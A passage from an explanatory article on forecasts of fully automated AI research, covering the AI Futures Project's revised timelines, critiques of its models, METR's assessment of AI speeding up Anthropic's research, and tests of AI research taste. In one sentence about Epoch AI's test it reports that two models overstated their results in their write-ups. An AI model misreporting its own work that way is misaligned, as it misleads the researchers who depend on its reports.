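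Neither number is very reliable. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, and they warn that the estimate of zero could be badly wrong if that number varied. The one-third ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

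Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on substitution inconclusive. They try to avoid relying on it by estimating how much research productivity rises with each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities. For acceleration to sustain itself, the rise would have to be about 15%, and they estimate that it was recently about 9% and is increasing. Because humans still do much of the research, these figures are weak evidence of how strong the feedback would be once a SAR exists.

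### Taste against harder ideas

The model that replaced the AI 2027 forecasts in December 2025 accounts for much of the objection. It includes computing power for experiments as an input, and faster coding matters less as experiments become the bottleneck. The AI Futures Project therefore asks whether research taste could drive an intelligence explosion without faster coding or new chips, which it calls a taste-only singularity.

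As Lifland explained on AXRP, the answer depends on two numbers. One is how much more cumulative research it takes to make software ten times as efficient, which reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. The other is how much the better taste of those more efficient AIs speeds up research. Progress driven by taste alone accelerates only if the pace of research grows by more than the work required.

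In the median case, each doubling of the research multiplier takes 20% longer than the last. A ten-fold gain in efficiency takes a little over twice the cumulative research, but the better taste it brings makes research only about 1.8 times as productive. This corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8. The quantity isn't quite the same as *r*, since it leaves out coding, but the median estimate has moved from well above 1 to below 1, where Erdil and Barnett expected it to be.

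If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, as in the 2025 model, ten doublings take about three times as long as the first. If each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first.

Most of this change comes from the new estimate of how fast AI's taste improves, which no longer depends on a guess about human-only years. The group combined its data on AI's progress at other tasks with researchers' opinions about the gap between median and top colleagues. This method is better, but it assumes that AI's taste will improve in the same way as its performance on those other tasks.

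The uncertainty is large in both directions. Doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in the 2025 model. The calculation also leaves out any limit on how good taste can get. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the best possible mind would choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best human, mainly because they saw no sign of diminishing returns among top researchers. They compared themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles out, acknowledging that they had little evidence.

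A fast takeoff is possible even if each doubling takes longer than the last, because companies will keep adding chips and automated coding still helps somewhat. The full model includes both factors and gives a 38% chance (matching the earlier figure by coincidence) of going from SC to superintelligence at least as fast as the 2025 median of about a year.

The chance of an explosion is also higher if SC comes early. Among simulations that reach it in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more than in the 2025 model, about twice the overall share. This is partly because the authors assumed that coding ability and taste tend to improve quickly or slowly together. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff are correlated, because companies will have more chips if automation takes longer.

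## When the milestone is expected, and on what evidence

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median date for SAR at July 2027, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to March 2028. FutureSearch estimated a longer gap between the superhuman coder (SC) and SAR, which implies a date of about October 2027. Both dates assume that SC arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario. The interval starts in that month because the first SC might already be a SAR.

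AI 2027 co-authors Kokotajlo and Lifland had median dates of 2028 and 2030 for the superhuman coder (SC), both later than the scenario's date. July 2027 was the expected date for SAR only if the first half of the scenario happened on schedule.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

The authors have since revised their forecasts several times, and the milestone they forecast has changed too. These are their overall medians, including adjustments for things their models leave out:

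| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder (AC) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The delay in December 2025 was larger than the dates suggest, because AC is easier to reach than SC. The change in November 2026 was also larger than the dates suggest, because SAR is harder to reach than AC. Lifland now expects a SAR more than two years before the date he gave in August for AI taking over coding.

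The first revisions followed criticism of the model behind the SC date. It extrapolated AI's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a person takes) that an AI can complete with a given success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had found that this horizon was growing exponentially. Kokotajlo and Lifland's team gave about 40% of the weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take

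4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite within 45 months, whatever its starting value. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger and computational physicist titotal noted that in these simulations, even an AI with a time horizon of one nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. Peter Johnson, another critic who examined the code, found that changing the starting horizon by a factor of about a million barely affected the results of this group of simulations.

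An infinite horizon makes sense for an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length. But the date this curve predicts hardly depends on what AI can do today, even though measurements of current abilities were the model's main empirical support. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted some of the corrections but still considered SC by 2027 a serious possibility. None of this affects the estimate that SAR follows SC by about four months.

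The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings, the change moved the predicted date of SC from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of that delay came from expecting less help from AI before SC. The old model had neglected diminishing returns to research, and a bug had inflated the speed-up from AIs that were only partway to SC. Another year came from including computing power for experiments, which Johnson had criticised the old model for leaving out. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added about a year, and so did updated estimates of other parameters.

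Lifland then added more time for undiscovered mistakes. Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model, though he felt that events would follow the AI 2027 story a year or two late. He also thought benchmark progress would more likely than not slow down soon.

Coding agents improved faster than either Kokotajlo or Lifland had expected. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon required for AC from three years to one, partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

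By August the authors had a method that didn't need time horizons at all. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every 5 months, and that AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This gives May 2028. (Kokotajlo's overall median of November 2027 also drew on other methods.)

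The starting value is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 would move AC to about May 2029, and starting from 4 to about September 2027. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately.

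In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the other authors expected it later. AXRP published its interview with Lifland that month but had recorded it months earlier, so the dates in it were already old.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November revision is based mostly on a report about one company. METR staff worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use.

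The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

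METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't properly check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers. Even the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is the hardest to assess, because METR's reasons for crediting AI with the continued acceleration are redacted.

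Anthropic also said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

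Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's numbers lead there directly. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

The AI 2027 story doesn't reach that level of acceleration until about five months later. This was a surprise, because in August the same group had judged that events were moving only 70–90% as fast as in the story. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November had been less than 4%.

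This estimate depends on the 1.9 figure, however. With the all-developer figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.3. A LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the published scores also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, combined with a 1.63-fold faster trend. That trend would give 1.5. METR's assessment is evidence against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to exclude.

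The figure of 1.7 isn't comparable with the multipliers of 5 for SC and 25 for SAR, because those cover only software and Anthropic's overall progress also comes from larger training runs. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, estimates that software must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, researchers' labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that labour is now sped up about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

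### Six ways to get from there to a date

In November, all of the authors forecast that SAR would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They used six methods:

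| Method | Date for SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | The model is right about how automation feeds back into progress |
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 | Recent progress continues at the same pace |
| Extrapolating software uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the one before |
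| Extrapolating how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 | Automation continues on its recent trend |
| Tom Davidson's simple takeoff model | Sometime in 2027 | AI can sustain an intelligence explosion through software alone |
| Extrapolating staff's reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Uplift grows exponentially and the reports are accurate |

The taste method gives July or September depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The per-point method gives December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year earlier. Several of the methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But staff may exaggerate in their self-reports, which would make the mid-2028 date too early.

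Agreement among the six is weaker support than it seems, because most of them use evidence from Anthropic and several start from the same METR report. If Anthropic's index overstates its recent progress, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The February date is the most fragile. The authors kept their existing model and discarded the simulations that didn't fit a 1.7-fold acceleration. But fewer than one in 25 of even Kokotajlo's simulations had reached that level, so the forecast comes from a small and extreme group. A model that gave the present such a low probability may have structural mistakes as well as wrong settings, and the authors looked for such mistakes. The date also moves later when they require the simulations to match an estimated 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026.

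Davidson, whose model is on the list, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's report was strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. A doubling of speed without a serious shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. It doesn't show that a serious shortage would also be avoided at much higher speeds.

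### Are AIs getting good at research itself?

Anthropic's speed-up doesn't necessarily mean that AI is close to SAR. Cotra estimates that software is improving two to three times as fast, well below the five-fold speed-up AI 2027 expects from superhuman coding alone. The index METR used also covers mostly tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have trained their models hardest. It warned that other work may not have sped up as much.

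In the typical simulation behind the February 2027 date, AI already had a median researcher's research taste in September 2026. Several tests from 2026 provide evidence on whether that is plausible.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent it.

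In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

METR's latest tests found a similar split. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), performance kept improving exponentially on some tasks, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

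These results fit the two-step picture in AI 2027, in which implementation is ahead of taste. They make a SAR by February 2027 look unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against one late that year. There are few tests, and Anthropic's internal models may be better than the public ones. Epoch's standard is also high, because it compares the models with a human idea that worked, and a median researcher might well fail to meet it too. But a SAR has to match the best researchers, so matching the median would not be enough.

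### Slower forecasts

Thomas Kwa of METR built a much simpler model in February 2026, with 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* bases it on Amdahl's Law. If AI can do a share *f* of the tasks in AI research, human labour goes

1 / (1 − *f*)

times as far. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as software improves and companies add chips, but it never reaches 100%.

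Kwa deliberately made several conservative assumptions, including that AI can't make up for a task it does badly by doing more of another, and that superhuman research taste gives no extra boost. Even so, Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

The model also predates METR's assessment. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25–50% of the tasks in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.3 to 2. Cotra's guess of an uplift of 10 for late 2026 would mean that AI can already do 90%. With its middle settings, the model wouldn't reach 90% for about another two years. If Cotra is roughly right, 2032 is too late even on Kwa's conservative assumptions, but if the true uplift is closer to 3, the model's projection is still roughly right.

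Ege Erdil, who argued in 2025 that shortages of data and computing power would hold back a software explosion, still expects a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. That may be much harder to reach than SAR, since a company could automate AI research long before AI took over the rest of the economy. Erdil's shorter-term forecast is easier to compare with the AI 2027 authors' views. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while they give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI, a similar level of ability, before 2028.
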